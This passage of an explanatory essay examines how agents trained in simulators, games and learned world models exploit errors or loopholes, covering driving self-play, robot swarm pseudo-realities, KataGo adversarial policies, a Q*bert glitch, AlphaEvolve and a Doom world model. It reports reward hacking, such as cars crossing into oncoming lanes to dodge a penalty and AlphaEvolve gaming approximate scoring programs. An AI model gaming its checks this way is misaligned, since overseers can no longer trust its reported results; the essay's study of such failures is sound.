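Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any single one. They define the gap as the largest difference, over all policies, between a policy's value in simulation and in reality. Their starting point is a limit on this gap for simulator *i*:

gap ≤ L × Δᵢ × γ/(1 − γ)

Here Δᵢ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, L measures how sharply a policy's value can change between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor. The mixture picks one of the simulators at random at every step, with fixed probabilities. The theorem assumes that some mixture has a smaller largest error than every simulator in it.

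Whether this is true depends on where the simulators go wrong. Suppose the real outcome of each action is fixed. Then the mixture's error in any one situation, under the paper's measure of distance, is the weighted average of the simulators' errors there. Take two simulators of a sliding puck:

| | Error on carpet | Error on ice | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 2 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
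| Simulator B | 10 cm | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| Equal mixture | 6 cm | 6 cm | 6 cm |

The mixture's largest error is smaller because A and B are inaccurate on different surfaces. If both were wrong by 10 centimetres on ice, every mixture would be too. This would be true even if A's puck went too far and B's stopped short, because each individual prediction would still be 10 centimetres out.

Besides this assumption, the proof relies on the mixture closest to reality, which nobody can identify without already knowing how the real robot behaves. It also assumes that each simulator's gap can reach the limit above. Otherwise, a smaller limit for the mixture would not guarantee a smaller gap. In the actual training, each simulated robot stays in one engine instead of switching at every step. The theorem shows how mixing could help, but not whether these four engines differ where they need to for mixing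 to help.

Lei and colleagues' software makes the engines more alike by giving them matching values for friction, contact, motors, gravity, the time step and the properties of the robot's parts. This lets one policy train in all of them. But if the friction value is wrong, it is wrong in every engine. The remaining differences come mainly from how the engines solve for contact and step through time.

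### Driving among strangers

Driving simulators can differ more widely, because they also vary in their maps, traffic rules and models of other drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a fast simulator called Gigaflow and trained a driving policy in it for 1.6 billion kilometres. They used self-play, in which the policy controls every car, and gave it no examples of human driving.

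The team then tested the policy on three benchmarks that other groups had built: CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the last of which they ran in the Waymax simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it beat the previous best result on each, even though those results came from specialist agents trained for that benchmark. This is stronger evidence than success in a slightly altered copy of Gigaflow. The nuPlan and Waymo scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, so the tests include information from outside any simulator.

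Still, the tests are not entirely independent of the training. *CaRL* (2025) points out that Gigaflow uses map material from CARLA. Gigaflow's policy also received the exact positions of other road users in CARLA, and Waymax likewise represents traffic as objects instead of camera images. Success on these benchmarks can't show that the policy would cope with a pedestrian its cameras had missed.

The policy's best-known result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from self-play in simulation, and testing a policy among copies of itself can be misleading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes planners trained by self-play that almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves. They caused about ten times as many collisions when driving among cars controlled by the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car in front. Training for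 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce this higher rate. The paper credits Gigaflow with a good remedy, giving the simulated drivers many different priorities during training.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tried the same general approach with a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its two policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. They scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99.

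Changing simulators can reveal behaviour that depends on the simulator. Early agents took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible in reality or in a more realistic simulator, so the team added a limit on tyre grip. The policies also steered too much or too little in CARLA, and made no real progress there, until the team randomly varied how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration.

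Tests in CARLA also exposed a loophole in the training objective. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. Some cars avoided the line by driving into the oncoming lane. A real car could do the same, so more accurate physics would not have revealed the problem. It showed up in CARLA because CARLA uses a different rule to detect violations.

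Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the violations and estimated that only 16% used the loophole. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA penalises but the training simulator did not. A low score in a second simulator may therefore reflect a different definition of success, and someone has to examine the failures to find out.

### How well pseudo-realities predict real robots

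The best test of this approach compares a second simulator's predictions with results on physical robots. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) used the term pseudo-reality for a simulator that stands in for the world in tests of a controller. They designed controllers for robot swarms in one model and ran them in another. This reproduced both the performance drops and the rank reversals that researchers had seen on real swarms.

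The two models run in the same program and differ only in their noise. Model B has three times as much noise in the wheels, 18 times as much in the light sensors and slightly more failures to locate neighbouring robots. A reality gap can therefore appear without any increase in complexity. However, the researchers chose B by trial and error because it reproduced a known reversal, so its success on that case is weak evidence that it can predict others.

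They provided a better test later. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had run on real robots, including the evolved swarms of Hasselmann and colleagues. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions. For each prediction, the error was:

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

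An error of 1 means that the prediction was wrong by the whole of the real score, and 0.26 means that it was wrong by about half. Ligot and Birattari also checked how often each simulator picked the better of two controllers, using 43,520 pairs. As well as model B, they tried models with randomly chosen noise:

| | Model A (used for design) | Model B | One random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
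| Better controller picked, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Both controllers from the same kind of method | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Controllers from different kinds of method | 51% | 67% | 60% |

Using a pseudo-reality made the predicted scores much more accurate, but it picked the better of two controllers only slightly more often than chance. It helped mainly when the two came from different kinds of method, such as an evolved neural network and a program assembled from hand-written behaviours. Among controllers of the same kind, it did no better than chance. Most controllers had only one trial on real robots, so luck in that trial also limits how accurately any simulator could predict the results.

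Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from the evolved networks. Their median error was almost 26 in model A and 1 in model B. An error of 26 means that a typical prediction was wrong by about five times the real score. For the other controllers, the median error was about 0.1 or less in both models. A team can therefore use a pseudo-reality to detect that its search method tends to exploit the simulator, but it gives little help in choosing among the strategies the search finds.

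Model B could have predicted better because it was more realistic. To check, Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers, half in each model, and ran them on real robots. Evolved networks lost 81% of their simulated performance when designed in model A and 86% when designed in model B. For the other design method, the losses were 29% and 25%. Designing in B brought no clear benefit, so B's better predictions seem to come from its being different from the model used for design.

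If a team repeatedly uses a second simulator to choose which policies to keep, the search will start to favour policies that suit both simulators' errors. The second simulator is then part of the training, so a fair test needs a third. This risk is growing as researchers test policies in a second simulator, called a pseudo-reality, instead of on robots. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for example, describes tests in which each controller ran ten times in the design model and ten times in a model with different noise.

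Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. Ligot and Birattari combined predictions from up to 500 models with random noise. The median error fell from 0.41 with one model to about 0.30 with 50, then stopped improving. It never got as low as the 0.26 from model B alone. The 500 models differed only in the same five noise settings, so they could not reveal an error in how the simulator handles friction.

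### Independent lies

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) traces the discussion to the biologist Richard Levins, who suggested in 1966 that scientists study a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

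A standard example concerns predators and prey. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. In the Lotka–Volterra model, they change at these rates:

change in *V* = *rV* − *aVP*

change in *P* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* is how effectively predators attack, and *b* is how well they turn prey into offspring. Setting both changes to zero gives the balance point:

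*V* = *m*/(*ab*) and *P* = *r*/*a*

A pesticide that kills both species raises *m* and lowers *r*. The balance point then has more prey and fewer predators, so spraying can increase the pest it was meant to kill. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect in models that limit the food supply and in simulations that track each animal. The result does not depend on the exact form of these equations, but all the models assume that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators.

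Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models is not an empirical test. If scientists know that at least one of the models is true, a result common to all of them must be true. But scientists usually don't know this, and if all the models are false, their agreement may come from a shared mistake. The objection is especially strong for robot simulators, which are all known to be false in some respect.

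Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that the method still has a use. As Harris summarises it, his version has four steps:

1. Find a result that several models have in common.
2. Find the central structure that the models share.
3. State the link between them as a conditional: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will show this result.
4. Investigate which conditions break the link.

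Weisberg thinks confidence in the conditional comes partly from earlier evidence that this type of model can represent such systems. For a robot, the conditional might be that a gait will work if the limbs are nearly rigid and the friction is above 0.4. Running the gait in several simulators can support the conditional, but only measurements of the robot and the floor can show that those conditions hold.

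Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues made a stronger argument in 2010. Modelers make some assumptions only to keep the mathematics manageable, and each may introduce errors. If scientists have no reason to expect two such assumptions to cause the same error, agreement between models that use different ones should make them more confident that the result comes from what the models share.

Harris rejects this argument by contrasting models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, the person probably does, because separate faults would be very unlikely to produce the same number. The scales agree because the person's weight acts on each of them. A model isn't acted on in this way by the thing it represents, so the truth of a result doesn't by itself explain why several models produce it.

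The models are also not independent. Even if an engineer already knows that a gait works on a real robot, learning that it works in one engine makes success in another more likely, because both use the same basic mechanics. Harris also discusses an objection from Jonah Schupbach that matters more for exploits. If the gait doesn't work in reality, a false success in one engine makes a false success in another more likely when both share unrealistic assumptions.

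Harris accepts that researchers can sometimes justify trusting a set of models, but they have to do so case by case. Trust in robot simulators may be easier to justify than trust in many scientific models, since engineers can measure a robot's mass, motors and friction and use the results in the program. These measurements connect the simulator to the real robot, which agreement between simulators does not do.

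According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, some philosophers deny that robustness can confirm anything, while others give it a limited role, such as narrowing the possibilities before experiments begin.

### What three passes are worth

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a strategy is tested in three simulators. It passes each test with probability 0.9 if it works in reality and 0.3 if it is an artefact. One pass multiplies the odds that the strategy is real by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the tests are independent, three passes multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the simulators share the error that matters and always give the same result, the second and third passes add no information, and the odds increase only threefold.

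The effect on the conclusion depends on how common real discoveries are to begin with:

| Chance the strategy is real before testing | After three independent passes | After three passes with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% |

Real simulators probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that a fifth of artefacts rely on an error found in every engine and pass each test as often as real strategies do, with probability 0.9. The rest pass with probability 0.15, so the average is still 0.3. With *n* engines, the odds are multiplied by:

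0.9*ⁿ* / (0.2 × 0.9*ⁿ* + 0.8 × 0.15*ⁿ*)

This gives 3 for one engine, 4.5 for two and 4.9 for three. The value can never exceed 5, however many engines the team adds, because the artefacts that rely on the shared error keep passing.

A failed test can be more informative than a pass. With the original probabilities, a real strategy fails 10% of the time and an artefact 70%, so one failure divides the odds that the strategy is real by 7. But if real strategies passed only half the time, as a fragile policy might, a failure would divide the odds by just 1.4. Lei and colleagues found low success rates in unfamiliar engines, which suggests that assuming a 90% pass rate for real strategies is often too optimistic.

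### What common engines share

At least with their usual settings, several widely used physics engines assume rigid limbs and motors that respond instantly, and they also simplify contact in the same two ways. They set the maximum friction to a fixed multiple of the force pressing two surfaces together, whatever the surfaces' speed, temperature or wear. They also calculate contact at only a few points, so they leave out how rubber or carpet deforms across the whole area of contact.

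Teams add further shared errors when they move a task between engines, because they usually copy the robot's masses and dimensions, the reward, and the rules for what the policy can sense. If the robot's listed mass is wrong by a kilogram, it will be wrong in every engine.

A useful second simulator therefore differs from the first in whatever the strategy depends on. Ten more engines with the same friction rule would hardly test the hypothetical gait that drags one foot quickly across the floor, but a single simulator in which friction changes with speed could show that the gait fails. If no such simulator exists, the team could pull the robot's foot across a real floor at several speeds and measure the force, which would test the friction rule without running the whole gait on the robot.

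## When is the simulator the world itself?

Nobody needs a second simulator to check a strategy for Go. The game consists of its rules, so a program that applies them correctly does not approximate anything. A domain like this is exact, which requires the program to get three things completely right:

1. which moves are legal in each situation
2. what each move leads to
3. how the result is scored

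In an exact domain, whatever is true in the simulator is true of the domain, so there is no reality gap for an agent to exploit. The agent can still exploit loopholes in the objective if the designers reward something other than winning under the rules.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls the larger area wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play at that stage. The part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves gave this one a probability of about one in 10,000, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

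The move needed no sim-to-real transfer, because the board in Seoul followed the same rules as the program. Whether it was a good move is a separate question. Exact rules give that question a definite answer, which depends on the value *v* of each position:

*v* = the final result, if the game is over

*v* = the highest *v* that Black can reach in one move, if it is Black's turn

*v* = the lowest *v* that White can reach in one move, if it is White's turn

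AlphaGo was playing Black, so move 37 was a best move if no other move led to a higher *v*. Nobody can carry out the calculation, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). AlphaGo instead estimated the value of positions with a neural network and a search through likely continuations. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself.

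These estimates can be wrong even though the simulator's rules are exact, and a program that picks the move with the highest estimate is prone to the optimiser's curse. Winning the game is also weak evidence that any one move was good, since AlphaGo was the stronger player and might have won with an ordinary move.

### What human players learned

Better evidence that Go programs found something useful comes from the people who studied them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the moves the program would have chosen, simulating about 10,000 game patterns per human move.

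Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better play. This suggests that players did more than memorise the programs' most common openings.

However, Shin and colleagues measured the quality of a move by a program's evaluation of it. If professionals copied a mistake that many programs share, their scores would go up while their play got worse. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the programs beat every human player and so must be right in most ordinary positions. The timing also can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, although it would be a strange coincidence if they didn't.

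Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its network that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried new positions.

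All four grandmasters improved. The group was small, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so the study shows that people can learn AlphaZero's ideas but not that every idea is sound. Still, no physical test was necessary, because an idea that a grandmaster has understood applies to any chessboard.

### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

A winning strategy in an exact domain may depend more on the opponent than on the game. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played only against fixed copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. As it improved, the team had it play later versions of KataGo, then let KataGo search more positions before each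 move.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so it has not found a better way to play Go in general.

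The adversary's captures were legal, so its games show that KataGo's confidence in those positions was wrong about Go itself. But luring the opponent into forming a ring works only if the opponent fails to see the danger, so the success of that plan is a fact about KataGo.

Other Go programs share the weakness that the adversary found in KataGo. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

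KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version that searched 32 positions per move had won all 50 games against the original adversary. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them:

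- More training on examples of the attack. An adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new one won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation behind the KataGo it beat.
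- A different kind of neural network, called a vision transformer. It also lost to attacks on rings of stones.

The last result suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network design. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training may be responsible, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn to judge rings correctly.

Even the rules of Go can differ between a simulator and a Go club. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon. The game ends when both players pass. At a Go club, the players would then agree that the adversary's scattered stones could not escape capture and remove them, and KataGo would win. The computer rules in these games left most such stones on the board, so the territory around them did not count for KataGo.

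Some people objected that KataGo had only been playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its features for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The strategy that beat it therefore works in one version of Go but not another, although a program can implement both exactly.

### A million points in an Atari game

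A video game's rules may exist only as code, which may contain mistakes. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the method made 798 random variations of a network with 1.7 million parameters, played the game with each, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

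In Q\*bert, the player changes the colour of cubes by jumping on them. One agent finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes started blinking and the score rose to almost a million, but the game did not go on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs, so it could not trigger the glitch reliably.

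There are two reasonable views of what the agent discovered. On the first, the game is whatever the program does. There are no real cubes for the code to misrepresent, and the program really awards the points. Many people who compete to finish video games quickly also use glitches and regard them as part of the game. On this view, the agent found a fact about Q\*bert that its players had missed.

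The second view is that the game is what its designers intended, and the code is an imperfect attempt to implement it. Finishing a level is supposed to lead to the next one. The agent was also playing a version for the Atari 2600 home console, not the arcade original. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, says in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", and he doubts that the arcade version would do the same. If "Q\*bert" means the arcade game or the intended rules, the million points are an artefact of faulty code in the Atari 2600 version.

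The disagreement is mostly about what the game's name refers to. "The Atari 2600 program awards these points" can be true while "the arcade game awards these points" is false. The claim about the Atari program still needs checking, because the agent played on an emulator, software that imitates the console. If the emulator caused the glitch, the original cartridge would not have it. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, another member wanted to see whether a person could repeat the trick on real hardware, which would be a good test.

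Another agent found a strategy that uses the game's ordinary rules rather than a glitch, though the designers probably did not expect anyone to play this way. The agent waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed it and died, which earned enough points to replace the life the agent had lost. The agent did this over and over.

### Racing lines in Gran Turismo

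Gran Turismo is a racing game that imitates real cars, so a strategy learned in it can be a discovery about the game, about driving or about both. In 2022, Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI described GT Sophy, which learned to race by reinforcement learning on PlayStation consoles running the game itself. In October 2021, a team of four Sophy agents beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo players by 104 points to 52.

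An agent that finds the fastest racing line (the path a car takes around the track) in Gran Turismo has discovered a fact about the game. The agent and the human players use the same program, so errors in its tyre physics can't make the lap time wrong. For someone driving a real car, though, the game is an ordinary simulator. If its raised kerbs have too little effect on the car, a line that crosses one at high speed may be the fastest in the game but cause a crash on a real track. Entering a bend wide and cutting towards the inside is more likely to transfer to a real track, because it makes the curve gentler whatever the tyres are like.

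It isn't always obvious which tricks work only in a game. On the last lap of a race at Martinsville, Virginia, in October 2022, the NASCAR driver Ross Chastain tried a move he remembered from a video game he had played as a child. He kept accelerating and let the outside wall steer his car around the final bend, passing five cars. Sliding along walls made the Habitat simulator's predictions unreliable, but a similar trick worked on a real track. NASCAR later announced that it would penalise the move.

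GT Sophy's races also show that a program can determine exactly how cars move without fully determining how a race is judged. The game can establish that Sophy finished first, but human judges decide whether it committed a foul, using rules of sportsmanship that Wurman and colleagues describe as important but under-specified. The team had to approximate these rules in the reward.

### Mathematics with an approximate referee

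A mathematical proof is a series of steps that follow fixed rules. A sound proof checker is a program that accepts only correct proofs, so any proof it accepts establishes a mathematical result without further assumptions about the world. But many searches look for a shape, a function or a set of points with a high score rather than a proof, and the program that calculates the score may be only approximate.

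In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites computer programs, a scoring program tests what they produce, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

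The first problem the team tried went badly. The goal was to find a function *f* that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For a function that is never negative, the score is:

score = smallest value of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* for any shift *t* from 0 to 1, divided by (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)²

Mathematicians had already found functions that score about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that received an impossibly high score.

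Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the curve has a narrow spike at each of these points and is zero everywhere else, the program will report a large area when there is almost none. Sims's twitching swimmers resulted from a similar numerical error, in approximating the motion of a body rather than an integral.

The team could recognise the false scores because they were above a proven limit. A score of 0.40 from the same error would have looked like a new record. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly.

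In another problem, the scoring program made a false assumption about geometry. The team was studying networks of points joined by links, and wanted to find the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles for every share of pairs that are linked. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The scoring program plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined neighbouring plotted points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area under those lines.

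But the true curve bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line between them can pass below it. A very large network can have no triangles when half of all pairs are linked, and as few as 22.2% of triples forming triangles when two-thirds are linked. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is about 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its total area was smaller than the true minimum.

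The team corrected this with a proven limit. Removing links can't create triangles, and adding links can raise the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of links. From each point, the new scoring program therefore drew a flat line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then used the lowest line at each position. In the example, the value halfway between the two networks becomes 22.2%, which is far too high, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by finding a real network in between. With this scoring, it converged on the correct curve.

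Even ordinary computer arithmetic can be too inexact, because the floating-point numbers used for most calculations keep only a limited number of digits. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring program that used floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A perfect score can also come from inadequate tests or a fault in the scoring. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which describes another project with AlphaEvolve, reports having to detect such scores.

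### From tested cases to a proof

A score can be exact and still cover only part of the claim. One of the 67 problems uses a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a recipe for sets of at most

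¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

A computer can count the points exactly for any particular prime, but there are infinitely many primes, so the recipe could fail on one that nobody has tried. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof that covers every prime. A third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For a similar recipe in four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

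*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) shows how an approximate search can lead to an exact conclusion. It concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ operations. Faster methods exist, and ω is the smallest exponent that any method can get arbitrarily close to as *n* grows. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote an optimisation program that took about five hours per run, to lower the known upper limit on ω.

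The optimisation used floating-point numbers, so its answer alone was not a proof. A separate program then checked it:

1. Round the solution to exact fractions, in a way that preserves the properties the proof needs.
2. Calculate everything else from these fractions without any rounding.
3. Replace each logarithm, which usually can't be written as a fraction, with a fraction that is slightly too high or too low, whichever makes the condition harder to meet.
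4. Confirm that the solution still meets every condition.

For example, if a condition requires a quantity to be less than the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693147…), the program can safely use 0.6931, because anything below 0.6931 is also below the true value. Rounding this way can make the final bound on ω slightly worse, but not false. If the search's solution had depended on a floating-point error, it would have failed the check.

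### Exact for which claim?

The new bound on ω is a mathematical fact, but it doesn't mean that computers will multiply matrices faster. It describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as the matrices get arbitrarily large, and the methods behind such records save time only on matrices far too large for practical use. Counting operations also leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory. The count is therefore a simplified model of running time and needs testing on real machines.

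A physics engine only approximates the world, but it is exact for claims about the engine itself. For example, box surfing is a winning strategy in hide-and-seek as OpenAI programmed it.

Whether a program is exact therefore depends on the particular claim being made and on where the program's rules came from. A program that learned the rules of Go from recorded games, instead of having them written into it, might allow an illegal capture in some rare position, and an agent trained in it could learn to rely on that mistake.

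## What changes when the simulator is learned from data?

A world model is a simulator learned from data instead of written from known rules or equations. A program that learned Go from recorded games would be one. To simulate folding cloth or an impatient customer this way, developers need enough recorded examples but don't have to work out equations. But a world model tends to make its largest errors in situations with few recorded examples, and a search for new strategies often leads to those situations.

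### How an agent practises inside predictions

Training a world model requires a recording of observations, such as video frames, and of the actions that went with them. A neural network receives the earlier observations and actions and predicts the next observation. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce:

loss = average of −log *p*(next observation, given earlier observations and actions)

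Here *p* is the probability the network gave to what happened. Many video models use a related method, in which they learn to restore frames that the training program has corrupted with noise. They can then generate a new frame from pure noise.

An agent can practise in a learned world model instead of the real environment. Its policy chooses an action, the world model generates an observation, and the policy responds to it. Another network often supplies the reward. Each generated observation becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small mistake can grow.

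A physics engine applies the same equations to every movement, including those nobody has tried. If one of its rules is wrong, an engineer can find and correct it, as happened with the PhysX constant that sent cans flying. A learned world model has only its training examples, which don't include strategies nobody has used.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, measured the effect of examples missing from the training data. They trained one video model on six hours of people demonstrating tasks with a robot arm, and another on six hours of the arm playing with the same objects by itself. They compared the predicted frames with real ones, using a score that is lower when two images look more alike. The two models did about equally well on successful attempts (0.084 for the demonstration model and 0.082 for the play model), but the demonstration model did clearly worse on missed grasps,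 which are rare in demonstrations (0.080 against 0.066). The most common mistake of the models trained on human data was to show a success where the real robot had failed.

Unlike the errors in the optimiser's curse, a learned simulator's errors may not average zero, because a model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success for unfamiliar attempts too.

### Fireballs that disappeared

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves sideways to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The procedure was:

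1. Record 10,000 games in which an agent moves at random.
2. Train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network, which has a memory, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies.
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to find a policy that survives as long as possible in the second network's predictions.
5. Run that policy in the actual game.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. The agent can't put out fireballs in the actual game, so the policy fails there.

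Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The predictions were wrong in situations unlike those in the recordings, and the policy moved into such situations. The policy also received the second network's memory as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. Dharna and colleagues describe such an agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

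To make the exploit harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness. Their second network gives a weight to each of several possible outcomes, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the unlikely ones occur. They raise each weight to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at τ = 1 a monster has a 10% chance of shooting. The chance rises to 16% at τ = 1.3, and falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and about one in 3.5 billion at 0.1.

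They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran it 100 times in the actual game:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the world model | Average steps survived in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies almost always survived in the model but did no better than random play in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the agent does, so any policy gets a near-perfect score and the result isn't evidence of a clever exploit.

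At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the game than in the model, where fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no apparent reason. At 1.30, the average score in the game fell, although scores varied much less from run to run. As with the noise in Jakobi's robot simulators, some randomness helped but too much was harmful. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing the policies in the actual game, and the equivalent tests on a real robot would be expensive.

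### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed three other defences. One is to train an ensemble, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to be similar where there are many examples and to differ where there are few. In 2018, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues found that policies trained in a single learned model exploited regions with too little data, which made training unstable. Training in an ensemble reduced the problem, because a policy had to succeed in several models. The same year, Kurtland Chua and colleagues used an ensemble to control a simulated running animal. Their method needed an eighth as much experience as one leading method without a world model, and 1/125 as much as another.

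Michael Janner and colleagues (2019) instead kept the imagined runs, or rollouts, short. Each rollout started from a state the agent had really visited and lasted only a few steps, so errors had little time to grow. On a simulated four-legged walker, their agent did as well after 300,000 steps of real experience as a leading method after 3 million.

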